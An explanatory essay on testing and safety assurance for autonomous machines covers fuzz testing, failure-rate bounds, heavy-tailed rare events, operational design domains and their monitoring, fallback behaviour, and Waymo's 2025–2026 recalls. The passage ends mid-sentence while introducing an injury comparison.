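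DriveFuzz, a testing program, found 30 new bugs in two driving systems. One appeared when a car's wheels slipped on a puddle. The wheels spun without moving the car forward, so the controller kept increasing the power to reach its target speed. When the tyres gripped dry road again, the car lurched and went out of control. The software lacked the stability control that ordinary cars have. An earlier testing program, AV-Fuzzer, couldn't have found this bug because it varied only the movements of two other vehicles. DriveFuzz could find it because Kim and colleagues had designed it to vary friction too.

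DriveFuzz also found three bugs in the simulator. In one, the simulator didn't properly carry out the driving system's steering commands, and the car crashed into a building. Engineers therefore need to check both simulated failures and simulated successes, since differences between the simulator and the real world can create failures or hide them.

By 2026, engineers could also have AI agents invent test scenarios. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used two language models that run on a laptop to test a simulated robot. The robot had learned by trial and error, in millions of random layouts, to visit numbered tiles around a circular room while avoiding obstacles. One model designs layouts from a written description of the room, the robot and its requirements, then revises them after the other model criticises them. The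 robot tries each layout 50 times. If it completes 45 runs or fewer, hits obstacles more than 24 times, or reaches less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model designs similar layouts. Otherwise, it designs different ones.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles in the AI-designed layouts. In one of them, which had a cluster of obstacles near the start, the robot collided 89 times in 50 runs and ran out of time in 15 of those runs. A safety engineer can use such a pattern, for example by training the robot further on crowded starts. Finding the pattern also moves it from ISO 21448's area of unknown hazardous scenarios to its area of known ones.

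However, the comparison probably overstates the AI method's advantage. Its layouts mostly had the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random ones had fewer on average, and a crowded room is harder in any arrangement. A random generator that always used the maximum would have been a fairer comparison. The AI-designed layouts also covered a narrower range of obstacle positions, and random generation found at least one very bad layout by chance. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

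Testers have no agreed way to tell when they have run enough scenarios. Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests run. Kim and colleagues found that this figure soon stops rising for driving systems, which run the same loops whatever happens on the road. Hodge and colleagues used the spread of path lengths, success rates and obstacle positions, but acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage.

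Engineers can also count the combinations of conditions that their tests cover. Suppose the delivery robot's maker lists six conditions, such as lighting, load and type of floor, with four values each. There are 4⁶, or 4,096, complete combinations but only 240 pairs of values. Each test covers 15 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair. Those tests might still miss a collision that requires a steep ramp, a heavy load and a slippery floor together. The maker can also reach 100% coverage without testing a wet floor if "wet" isn't on the list of floor types.

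### What a record without failures proves

Testers can also run the machine in its real surroundings and count failures. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in n hours is e^(−λn). The highest rate that still gives a clean record at least a 5% chance satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

If a system runs for n hours of testing without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. After 300 hours without a failure, a tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below one failure per 100 hours, but not that it is below one per 1,000. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

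The same rule works for stops. If the delivery robot completes 1,000 stops on dry floors without touching anyone, the upper bound on its contact rate is 0.3%. In the earlier example, its actual rate on dry floors is 0.1%, which gives it a 37% chance of completing 1,000 stops without contact. The record is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't show that the robot never hits people.

Testing for rare accidents can require an impractical amount of driving. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its developer would need about 300 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, on Schneier on Security, cites the 2016 paper *Driving to Safety* as arguing that developers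 will need other kinds of evidence. Miles driven before a major software change are also weaker evidence, because a different system drove them.

The bound applies only to the operational profile under test. Suppose the robot completes 1,000 stops without contact, 50 of them on wet floors. The bound for wet floors alone is 3/50, or 6%. Even if the robot never failed on dry floors, its overall failure rate in a hospital where half the stops are on wet floors could be 3%, ten times the 0.3% bound for the building where it passed the test.

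### Estimating the surprises still to come

Most long tests produce surprises, and engineers can learn from how often each kind recurs. Suppose the delivery company logs 40 surprises in 20,000 deliveries, and 12 of them are of a kind that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind at 12/40, or 30%. The reasoning is that if engineers removed one surprise from the log at random, its kind would be missing from the other 39 only if it was one of those 12.

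If the company fixes every kind of surprise it has seen, and every fix works, about 30% of the surprises will remain, or 12 in every 20,000 deliveries instead of 40. Because the log is so short, the 30% could easily be off by 10 percentage points. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the surprises. An engineer who files spilled coffee and mopped floors separately will count more kinds than one who files both under "slippery".

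Small probabilities are harder to estimate. Ohannessian and Mossel proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that, without further assumptions, no method can reliably estimate the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen to within a given percentage of its true value. If the true chance is 0.01%, an estimate of 0.001% is off by only 0.009 percentage points but is too low by a factor of ten.

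### Can engineers fix surprises one at a time?

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that the number of possible kinds of surprise limits what testing and fixing can achieve. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, and the other has 100,000, each a thousand times rarer. In both, the developer tests for a billion miles and fixes every kind that appears. The last row of the table adds the Good–Turing estimate before the fixes.

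| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of kinds that appear | nearly all | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | very many, with luck | 1.01 million |
| Chance that the next surprise is new | close to 0% | about 99% |

In the second world, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand fixes make the car only 1% safer. Halving the rate of surprises this way would take about 69 billion miles of testing. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because many rare events together account for much of the risk. The developer can tell the two worlds apart because nearly every kind of surprise found in the second appears only once during testing.

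Koopman thinks real roads are heavy-tailed, and points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car has to respond differently to a stop sign held by a construction worker than to one fixed in the ground with someone leaning on the pole. Roads can also be slippery in dry weather because of spilled liquid, oil or sand. Places and local customs keep changing, and retraining a learned system on a surprise doesn't always fix its behaviour. Koopman accepts that developers needn't catch every case, only enough to make the remaining risk acceptable, but expects that to take at least a decade, if it is possible at all.

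Proponents of large fleets and simulation reasonably reply that thousands of cars can cover a billion miles far sooner than a few test cars, and that a simulator can turn each surprise into thousands of variations. Stanford HAI reports that a survey by Corso and colleagues of programs that search simulations for failures found reason to hope that simulation will one day provide enough confidence, though work remains. A commenter on the forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* adds that possible failures can be numerous without being likely. In the commenter's view, engineers could build a superhuman driver by fixing problems one at a time, provided that each "problem" is broad.

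That condition seems decisive. Koopman's calculation assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise. If the 100,000 kinds instead fall into 2,000 families of 50, and fixing one member fixes its whole family, then 39% of the families appear in a billion miles, and the distance between surprises rises to 1.65 million miles instead of 1.01 million. With 100 families of 1,000, the second world becomes as easy as the first.

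Some fixes cover many conditions. If the delivery robot starts braking at 1.4 metres, it stops in time after mopping, spilled coffee or rain from people's shoes, as long as friction stays above 0.15. Other fixes are narrow. A rule about construction workers with stop signs won't help with children who have stop signs on their backpacks. The arguments on both sides include no measurements of how widely fixes carry over in practice, and simulation helps only with the kinds of variation its designers included. A developer could get some evidence by fixing the known problems and recording whether new kinds of surprise become rarer.

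Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. But it adds that a vehicle also needs to detect surprises, so that it can stay safe in situations nobody prepared it for.

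## How are operating limits set, and can a machine tell when it has left them?

A vehicle can recognise that it has left the conditions it was designed for only if its makers have recorded those conditions. Makers of automated vehicles record them in a statement called an operational design domain (ODD). On the road, the vehicle compares its surroundings with the ODD and slows down, stops or calls for a person if they no longer match. This works only if the ODD includes the conditions that matter and the vehicle can measure them. The delivery robot could fail on a wet floor because its ODD omits wet floors or because it cannot detect them.

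### What an ODD lists

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, which defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The 2014 edition more often used "driving mode", meaning a type of driving such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. The next edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), used ODD instead for many of these uses, and the newer term also covers places, weather, speeds and times of day. For example, a car's ODD might be a single military base, in daylight, at less than 25 miles per hour.

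An ODD can also require something to be present. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, quotes SAE's 2018 definition, which includes the "requisite presence or absence" of certain traffic or road characteristics. An ODD for the Mars helicopter Ingenuity could have required ground with enough pebbles for its camera to track.

ISO 34503, published in 2023, sorts the conditions for road vehicles into three groups. Scenery is everything with a fixed location, such as junctions, signs, slopes and the road surface. Environmental conditions include weather, light, airborne particles and wireless connections. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. The same groups also work for a corridor. A short ODD for the delivery robot might look like this:

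| Group | Attribute | Limit | How the robot could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | place | corridors on floors 1 to 4 | position on its map |
| Scenery | slope | no steeper than 1 in 20 | tilt sensor |
| Scenery | floor surface | friction of at least 0.34 | no direct way |
| Environment | light | at least 50 lux | light sensor |
| Environment | connection | radio link to the porters' desk | signal strength |
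| Dynamic | people | no more than ten in view | laser scanner |
| Dynamic | the robot's speed | up to 2 metres per second | wheel sensor |

Under ISO 34503, a developer who names a broad condition includes everything the standard lists under it, so leaving out a specific condition would not protect the maker. A car whose operational design domain includes "rain" has to cope with a cloudburst, unless the developer specifies light rain of less than 2.5 millimetres per hour. A named zone also includes everything inside it that the developer doesn't exclude. By this rule, "office corridors" includes freshly mopped ones unless the maker excludes them.

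ISO 34503 also distinguishes the ODD, which describes the machine, from the target operational domain, which describes where the machine will work. According to the standard, no practical ODD will cover everything that can happen there. The vehicle therefore needs a fallback for situations outside its ODD.

### Combinations and hidden conditions

Slopes and slippery floors are more dangerous together than separately, but the table doesn't account for this because it limits each on its own. On a slope of 1 in 20 with a friction coefficient of 0.36, the robot is within every limit but needs 66 centimetres to stop and has only 60.

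One remedy is to make one limit depend on another. ISO 34503 gives the example of a car that may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. For the robot on a level floor, the maker could allow 2 metres per second where the coefficient of friction is at least 0.34, and 1.3 metres per second where it is between 0.15 and 0.34. The robot could then keep working on wet floors. But the seven attributes in the table form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, and few of these combinations have a formula like the one for stopping distance.

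These speed limits also depend on friction, which the robot can't measure until its wheels push against the floor. ISO 34503 requires every attribute to have an objective measurement and limits that let the vehicle tell whether it is still within them. The maker could use a moisture sensor or the cleaners' timetable instead of measuring friction, but a moisture sensor won't detect dry sand or fresh polish, and a timetable is useful only if the cleaners keep to it. Rain is a similarly imperfect guide to grip in ISO's example.

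In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) discuss the same difficulty for an imaginary AI adviser to air traffic controllers. They suggest warning the controller near the edge of the ODD, or adding a safety margin around the conditions that designers expect. They also caution that the edge may be hard to detect and that checking whether an ODD is right remains an open research question. A margin would help the robot, because if it braked 0.82 metres from people, it could stop on floors with friction as low as 0.25, some way below the stated limit. It would still slide into people on the mopped floor, where friction is 0.15.

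### Working out the limits from recordings

Experts usually write an ODD early in development, before anyone has much experience of the system. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead derives an ODD afterwards from recorded conditions.

The simplest way to set limits from a robot's records is to draw the tightest boundary without dents around all of them, called a convex hull. But the hull also encloses any gaps between the records. Suppose a delivery robot's log covers 8:00 to 11:30 and 14:00 to 17:00, because the robot is parked over lunch, when the corridors are crowded. For a single quantity such as time, the convex hull is everything between the earliest and latest values, so it includes 12:45, when the robot has never driven.

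Christensen and colleagues instead place a bell-shaped hill of height 1 on each record. For a single quantity x, the height of the hill around record i is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²))

where σᵢ sets the hill's width. Hills are wider where records are close together and narrower around an isolated record, so one odd record doesn't extend the domain far. The hills combine into a single score, called the affinity:

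α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

A condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. If the robot's log has one record every half hour and each σ is half an hour, the affinity is 0.99 at 10:15 but 0.09 at 12:45. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore exclude lunchtime.

Christensen and colleagues choose the threshold by holding back some of the records and deciding what share of these ordinary conditions the ODD may wrongly exclude, such as 10%. If they also have examples of conditions that are definitely outside the ODD, they narrow the most influential hills until the affinity at each example is low enough.

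The researchers tested the method on early versions of an aircraft collision avoidance system, which has one part for vertical manoeuvres and another for horizontal ones. The vertical part had 622,110 records and the horizontal part 385,925. The researchers knew the correct ODD for each part, so they could check the result against a million test conditions. More than 99% of the conditions that the derived ODD accepted were inside the correct one. But with the threshold set for 10% wrong exclusions, it recognised only 59% of the conditions inside the correct ODD for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. This was mainly because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the correct ODD, while the test conditions were spread widely over it.

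In another test, they treated one region of the vertical part's records as forbidden and checked how often each method wrongly accepted conditions from it. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of them and the new method 4.2%. After they added examples from the forbidden region, the new method accepted only 0.55%. That last figure is for a region the engineers already knew about, and the method doesn't guarantee similar results for dangerous conditions that nobody has labelled.

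In tests on artificial two-dimensional domains with 1,000 records, the new method came close to the best existing statistical method at separating conditions inside the ODD from those outside it, but didn't clearly beat it. Its main advantage for certification is that the same records always give the same ODD, whatever order an engineer enters them in. It was less dependable with five quantities and sparse records, where the result at a fixed threshold varied greatly with the width of the hills.

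A more basic limitation is that the method identifies conditions with plentiful records, which aren't necessarily safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting ODD includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and excludes safe ones that don't. The delivery robot's log contains no measurement of friction, so an ODD derived from it would set no limit on grip. Christensen and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement expert knowledge.

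### How a machine monitors its limits

An ODD on paper doesn't stop a machine from leaving it. Guidance from the University of York asks developers to show that a vehicle operates safely within its conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. ISO 34503 describes a similar process, which for the robot would have four steps:

1. The robot measures its position, tilt, speed, light level and radio signal several times a second.
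2. It compares these values with the limits in its ODD, including limits that depend on one another.
3. It decides whether to continue, slow down, call a porter or stop.
4. If it can't continue, it reaches a minimal risk condition, such as a stop beside the wall, and waits there.

The comparison should cover the conditions ahead of the machine, because a machine that detects a limit only after crossing it has less room to respond. To slow from 2 to 1.3 metres per second, the robot needs 24 centimetres of dry floor but 78 centimetres of wet floor. It can enter a wet patch at a safe speed if it detects the patch from half a metre away, but if it detects the patch only on arrival, it will travel the first 78 centimetres too fast.

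When a value hovers around a limit, the system can switch back and forth repeatedly. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that is green when a reading is above 50% and red otherwise, so tiny fluctuations around 50% keep changing its color. The usual fix is hysteresis, which means using one limit for switching and a different one for switching back. The robot could slow down when its estimate of friction falls below 0.34 and speed up again only once the estimate exceeds 0.40.

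A person can also do some of the monitoring. ISO 34503 allows a safety operator or dispatcher to do it during trials. In the office, a cleaner could warn the robot earlier than any onboard sensor by pressing a button before mopping, but only if the cleaner remembers to press it.

### Checking for slip and for unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check a stated condition directly. To check grip, the robot can compare its speed over the floor, v, with the speed of its wheels, which is their rate of rotation ω times their radius r. The relative difference is called slip:

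s = (v − ωr) / v

Slip is 0 when the wheels roll freely and 1 when they are locked and the robot slides. The wheel sensor measures only ωr, so the robot needs a separate measurement of v, for instance from its laser scanner.

A robot can learn little from wheel slip while it cruises at a steady speed, because the wheels then need hardly any grip. It could test the floor by tapping its brakes. Slowing at 3.3 metres per second squared requires friction of 0.34, so if the wheels slip when it brakes that hard, the floor is below the limit. A tap of a tenth of a second would slow the robot by a sixth and show whether the floor was too slippery before anyone stepped out. But the tap tests only the floor under the wheels, and the next metre of corridor may be more slippery.

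Other monitors detect some kinds of distribution shift by scoring how far each new input lies from the training data and raising an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Christensen and colleagues point out that their affinity can serve this purpose, and that a gradual score allows a warning before the system reaches the limit. They left out neural-network detectors because each would need its own training, safety argument and ODD.

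The two kinds of monitor catch different things.

| Condition in the corridor | Slip check | Detector of unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| mopped floor that looks dry to the sensors | alarm once the wheels slip | no alarm |
| smoke | no alarm | alarm, and the robot should stop |
| Christmas tree against the wall | no alarm | alarm, though the robot could safely pass |

The second kind of detector checks for unfamiliar conditions rather than dangerous ones, so even when it works correctly, it can miss the wet floor or stop the machine for the harmless tree.

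### Missed exits and false alarms

Every monitor can miss a real exit from the ODD or raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Moving the threshold usually reduces one error rate and raises the other. In the aircraft tests, the new method accepted 4.2% of forbidden conditions, which are missed exits, and the engineers allowed it to exclude 10% of ordinary conditions, which are false alarms.

The delivery robot's sensor takes 20 readings a second, so a monitor with an error rate of 10% per reading would produce an average of two false alarms a second, making it unusable. The robot could wait for six alarms in a row, which would happen by chance only one time in a million if the readings were independent. But six readings take a quarter of a second, in which the robot covers half a metre, most of its braking distance. The readings also aren't independent, because a new lamp can make all of them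 look unusual for weeks.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often the condition occurs. Suppose a slip check detects 95% of wet stretches of corridor and raises a false alarm on 2% of dry ones. If 5% of 1,000 stretches are wet, about 48 alarms will be correct and 19 false. If only 0.5% are wet, about 5 will be correct and 20 false. A manager who sees four false alarms for every real one may well switch the monitor off.

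An imperfect monitor can still be worth having. In the earlier example, the robot touched someone in 4% of stops on wet floors and 0.1% on dry ones, an overall rate of 0.295%. If the slip check makes the robot slow down in time on 95% of wet stretches, and slowing makes those stretches as safe as dry ones, the overall rate falls to 0.11%. Most of the remaining contacts happen on dry floors, which the slip check doesn't prevent.

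### When stopping is not safe

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* described a minimal risk condition in 2016 as one that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle can't or shouldn't finish its trip. A later edition (ISO and SAE International, 2021) narrowed this to a "stable, stopped condition". A car can reach one by stopping in its lane, pulling off the road or driving back to its depot, and the definition allows some crash risk to remain.

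"Stop wherever you are" is the easiest rule to program, but the maker also has to specify where the machine must not stop. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and stalled robotaxis have blocked streets. The delivery robot could block a fire door or force people to walk around it on the wet part of the floor.

To reach a better place, the vehicle may have to keep driving in conditions it wasn't designed for. The 2021 edition allows an automated system to operate temporarily outside its ODD during the fallback, perhaps at reduced speed. A robot that detects the wet floor halfway down the corridor has to brake on it or roll slowly to the end, and the maker should test both. The maker's responsibility therefore extends beyond the ODD, because the machine needs some competence there.

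Equipment can also fail at the same moment. The 2021 edition describes a car that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup to reach a minimal risk condition. If a failure disables the automated system altogether, a separate vehicle function may bring the car to a controlled stop in its path.

### Why handing over takes time

Instead of stopping, a machine can alert a person to take over. Cars at Level 3 of SAE's scale drive themselves within their ODD but rely on someone who is ready to respond. A Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself when there is a clear hard shoulder, but it isn't guaranteed to reach a safe stop everywhere. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop without help.

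After requesting help, a Level 3 system has to keep driving for at least several seconds. At 70 km/h, a car covers 97 metres in five seconds, so it must either detect the edge of its ODD from that distance or be able to drive safely for five seconds beyond it. It can do neither when it meets a sudden patch of ice. The delivery robot would cover 10 metres in the same time, but because it works indoors, it can usually stop before calling a porter.

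People also need to know that they should act. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, which it illustrates with a person who responds to a fire alarm without having watched it. The person in a Level 3 car doesn't have to watch the road, but has to respond to a request to take over or to an obvious failure, such as a broken steering part that pulls the car sideways. If the system doesn't detect that it has left its ODD, it makes no request. The person has no duty to notice either, so there is no handover unless the car's behaviour reveals the problem.

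Having a person take over doesn't always improve the situation. A Level 4 system may refuse to let a passenger take control during a fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash. Larwood and colleagues warn that people under pressure who repeatedly receive advice they can't understand may start to ignore it or follow it blindly.

UN News (2026) reports that a draft UN regulation would require automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers would have to demonstrate this in simulations, on test tracks and on real roads, then keep monitoring and reporting performance after release. The vehicles would also have to record safety data. According to the United Nations (2026), the draft will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026. One amendment from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs,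 replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which seems more accurate for a car stopped in a traffic lane.

### Limits for general AI systems

An ODD is easiest to write for a machine with one job, but a language model can draft contracts, answer medical questions and write software. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that such general systems have so many possible applications that assessing their risks has become intractable, and proposes giving them ODDs too.

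Khlaaf replaces weather and road types with five categories: the area of application, the people involved, how a hazard arises (such as through training data or a user interface), legally protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. Assessors choose an application and work through combinations of the other categories, recording what could go wrong, how likely it is and how severe it would be. They then reduce the risks and repeat the assessment until no unacceptable risks remain.

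One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that classifies skin cancer. The application is human health, the hazard arises from training data that underrepresents some groups, and the protected characteristic is race. The triggering event is use on darker skin, where the program may miss cancers. An assessor who checked only average accuracy could overlook this problem.

One objection is that a system sold for open-ended use has no natural boundary, because almost nothing falls outside its advertised purpose. A car leaves its operational design domain (ODD) at a certain rainfall or on a certain street, but a conversation with a chatbot can move from holiday plans to medication in one sentence.

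Khlaaf replies that engineers should assess a general model's risks separately for each intended application, and don't need to assess every conceivable use first. Even a hazard that appears in several applications should be assessed in each, because its causes and consequences can differ. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no standard procedure certifies a generic vehicle for every domain.

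This answer suits a company that builds a product on a general model. A hotel that uses one to take bookings can define its purpose, test typical requests and decide what the system should do with others. The answer works less well for a general assistant sold directly to the public, because nobody chooses an application before the user types. The developer can assess the most common uses, but the rest are a long tail of unusual requests, like the surprises a car meets on the road. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihoods to future work, so assessors may be able to list an application's hazards without knowing how to rank them.

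Monitoring is harder too. The robot can compare its tilt with a number, but the hotel's system has to judge from the wording whether a request is about a booking. That will probably take another learned model, which needs an ODD of its own, as Christensen and colleagues warn about neural detectors. The system also needs a minimal risk condition. For most stray questions, it is enough to decline and refer the guest to the front desk. For a guest who reports chest pain at night, a refusal could be as dangerous as a car stopped in a motorway lane, so the hotel would have to plan a handover for that case in advance.

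## What have robotaxis shown, and do regulators call such failures defects?

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, carries passengers in driverless cars in more than a dozen American urban areas. In 2025 and 2026 these robotaxis repeatedly met conditions they handled badly. The record is unusually detailed because manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which publishes the reports. Waymo owns every car it recalls, so it sends the cars new software or keeps them off certain roads, without letters to owners or visits to a garage. Waymo writes the reports itself, which makes them good evidence of what the cars did but weaker evidence of how well the remedies worked.

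### Gates, school buses and dark traffic lights

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers. When Waymo announced the recall in May 2025, all 1,212 cars had been running newer software for months. The company said it was recalling the old version "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations".

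American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then set off again too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this happened because two parts of the software interacted. An older part moved the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After Waymo added a new method for predicting what other road users would do, the cars began to calculate that they were blocking the bus they were waiting for. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It corrected the software in November and recalled 3,067 cars in December.

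Gates and school buses are common on the streets where Waymo operates. The cars failed in their intended use, so a change in conditions isn't needed to explain these two recalls.

A real change in road conditions came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation blacked out a large part of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo cars stood still at junctions and added to the jams until the company suspended its service. The cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they would sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before going. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation arrived faster than its staff could answer them. It planned to send the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross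 more decisively.

The arrangement depended on the assumption that few cars would need help at the same time. In an invented example, 500 cars each request help once an hour, and each request takes an employee half a minute. That adds up to about 4.2 hours of work every hour, so five employees can just keep up. If a power cut makes each car request help ten times an hour, the work rises to about 42 hours every hour, and five employees fall further and further behind. The waiting cars can then block the city even though each one is following its rule correctly.

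### Floods and freeway construction in spring 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads.

Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain (ODD) the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to bar them from times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo recalled all 3,791 cars in May and told NHTSA that it was excluding "additional operating conditions", which implies that the stretch of road had been within the ODD that morning. The company called the restrictions an interim remedy and was still developing a final one.

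Also in April, on two days, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into construction zones. The closures were planned, so somebody could have told Waymo about them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company stopped its freeway service again and, in June, recalled 3,871 cars. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also began to check for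 planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. It started to resume freeway service on 25 June.

### November 2026

After the June remedy, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A day later, a Waymo car tried to overtake police running a rolling roadblock. In this manoeuvre, a patrol car zigzags slowly across all lanes with its lights on, so that no one can pass and crews can clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to get by, but the police blocked it.

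California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses self-driving cars in the state, banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways on 11 November, calling their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that cars had kept entering construction zones despite the corrective steps taken after 18 May (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, which the order did not require. The areas outside California that lost the service were Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

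On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no final remedy, so its cars are staying off freeways for now. The other concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver who has been told to wait will usually keep waiting when a bus passes in front of the officer. Waymo finished the software update for this problem on 6 November, two weeks before the recall became public.

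On 18 November, between the ban and the recalls, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Some of the remaining cars got stuck. One stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, also quotes a passenger who spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times and who could no longer reach the company's support line. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m.

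Human drivers also got into trouble that morning, and firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars in floodwater. Stopping at the edge of a flood is more sensible than driving in, but the Waymo on Oak Street had stopped in a bad place and stayed there. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that the company agreed to suspend its San Francisco service before the next storm, on 23 November.

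### Did a fix for one condition help with the next?

| Condition | Within Waymo's limits at the time? | What happened after the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| School bus with flashing lights | yes | more violations |
| Dark traffic lights | yes | no comparable power cut to test it, but new jams in the floods |
| Flooded faster road | yes, until that afternoon or evening at the latest | cars stopped at floodwater and blocked streets |
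| Freeway construction | the freeway yes, the closed lanes no | 11 more incidents in closed lanes |
| Officer directing traffic | yes | too early to tell |
| Flooded city streets | yes, until the service stopped | Waymo suspended service before the next storm |

The middle column is partly inferred from where Waymo let its cars drive and what it excluded afterwards. Freeway construction differs from the other cases because the cars left their limits by driving into closed lanes, while their surroundings stayed the same. They were allowed on the freeway but not in those lanes.

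The school-bus update may not work even in the condition it was written for. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether it had failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said the update was in place, according to Claims Journal.

For freeway construction, there were 13 entries between 11 April and 18 May, before the June remedy, and 11 between 1 October and 9 November, after it. Both periods lasted between five and six weeks. The similar counts show that the remedy was not good enough for the California DMV, but they don't prove that the new software was useless, because Waymo had more cars by November and the reports don't give their freeway mileage or the number of closures they passed correctly.

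The June remedy's new software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A patrol car zigzagging across an open freeway might not look like one, which may be why the remedy didn't help at the police roadblock. Koopman's argument about rare surprises depended on how many of them a single fix removes, and this fix seems to have been narrow.

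The flood cases were different. In April, the car failed to stop when it should have, and in November, the cars stopped and became obstacles. Waymo has not said whether the changes it made after April caused the later stops, and the April recall was about faster roads.

The incidents also came in clusters. Of the 24 entries into closed freeway lanes, 15 happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Waymo's cars run nearly the same software, so a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next, whereas a human driver who misreads a line of cones is usually followed by others who read it correctly.

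### Fewer injuries than human drivers

Despite all this, Waymo's cars have a much better injury record than human drivers on the same kinds of street. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes a comparison for that distance:

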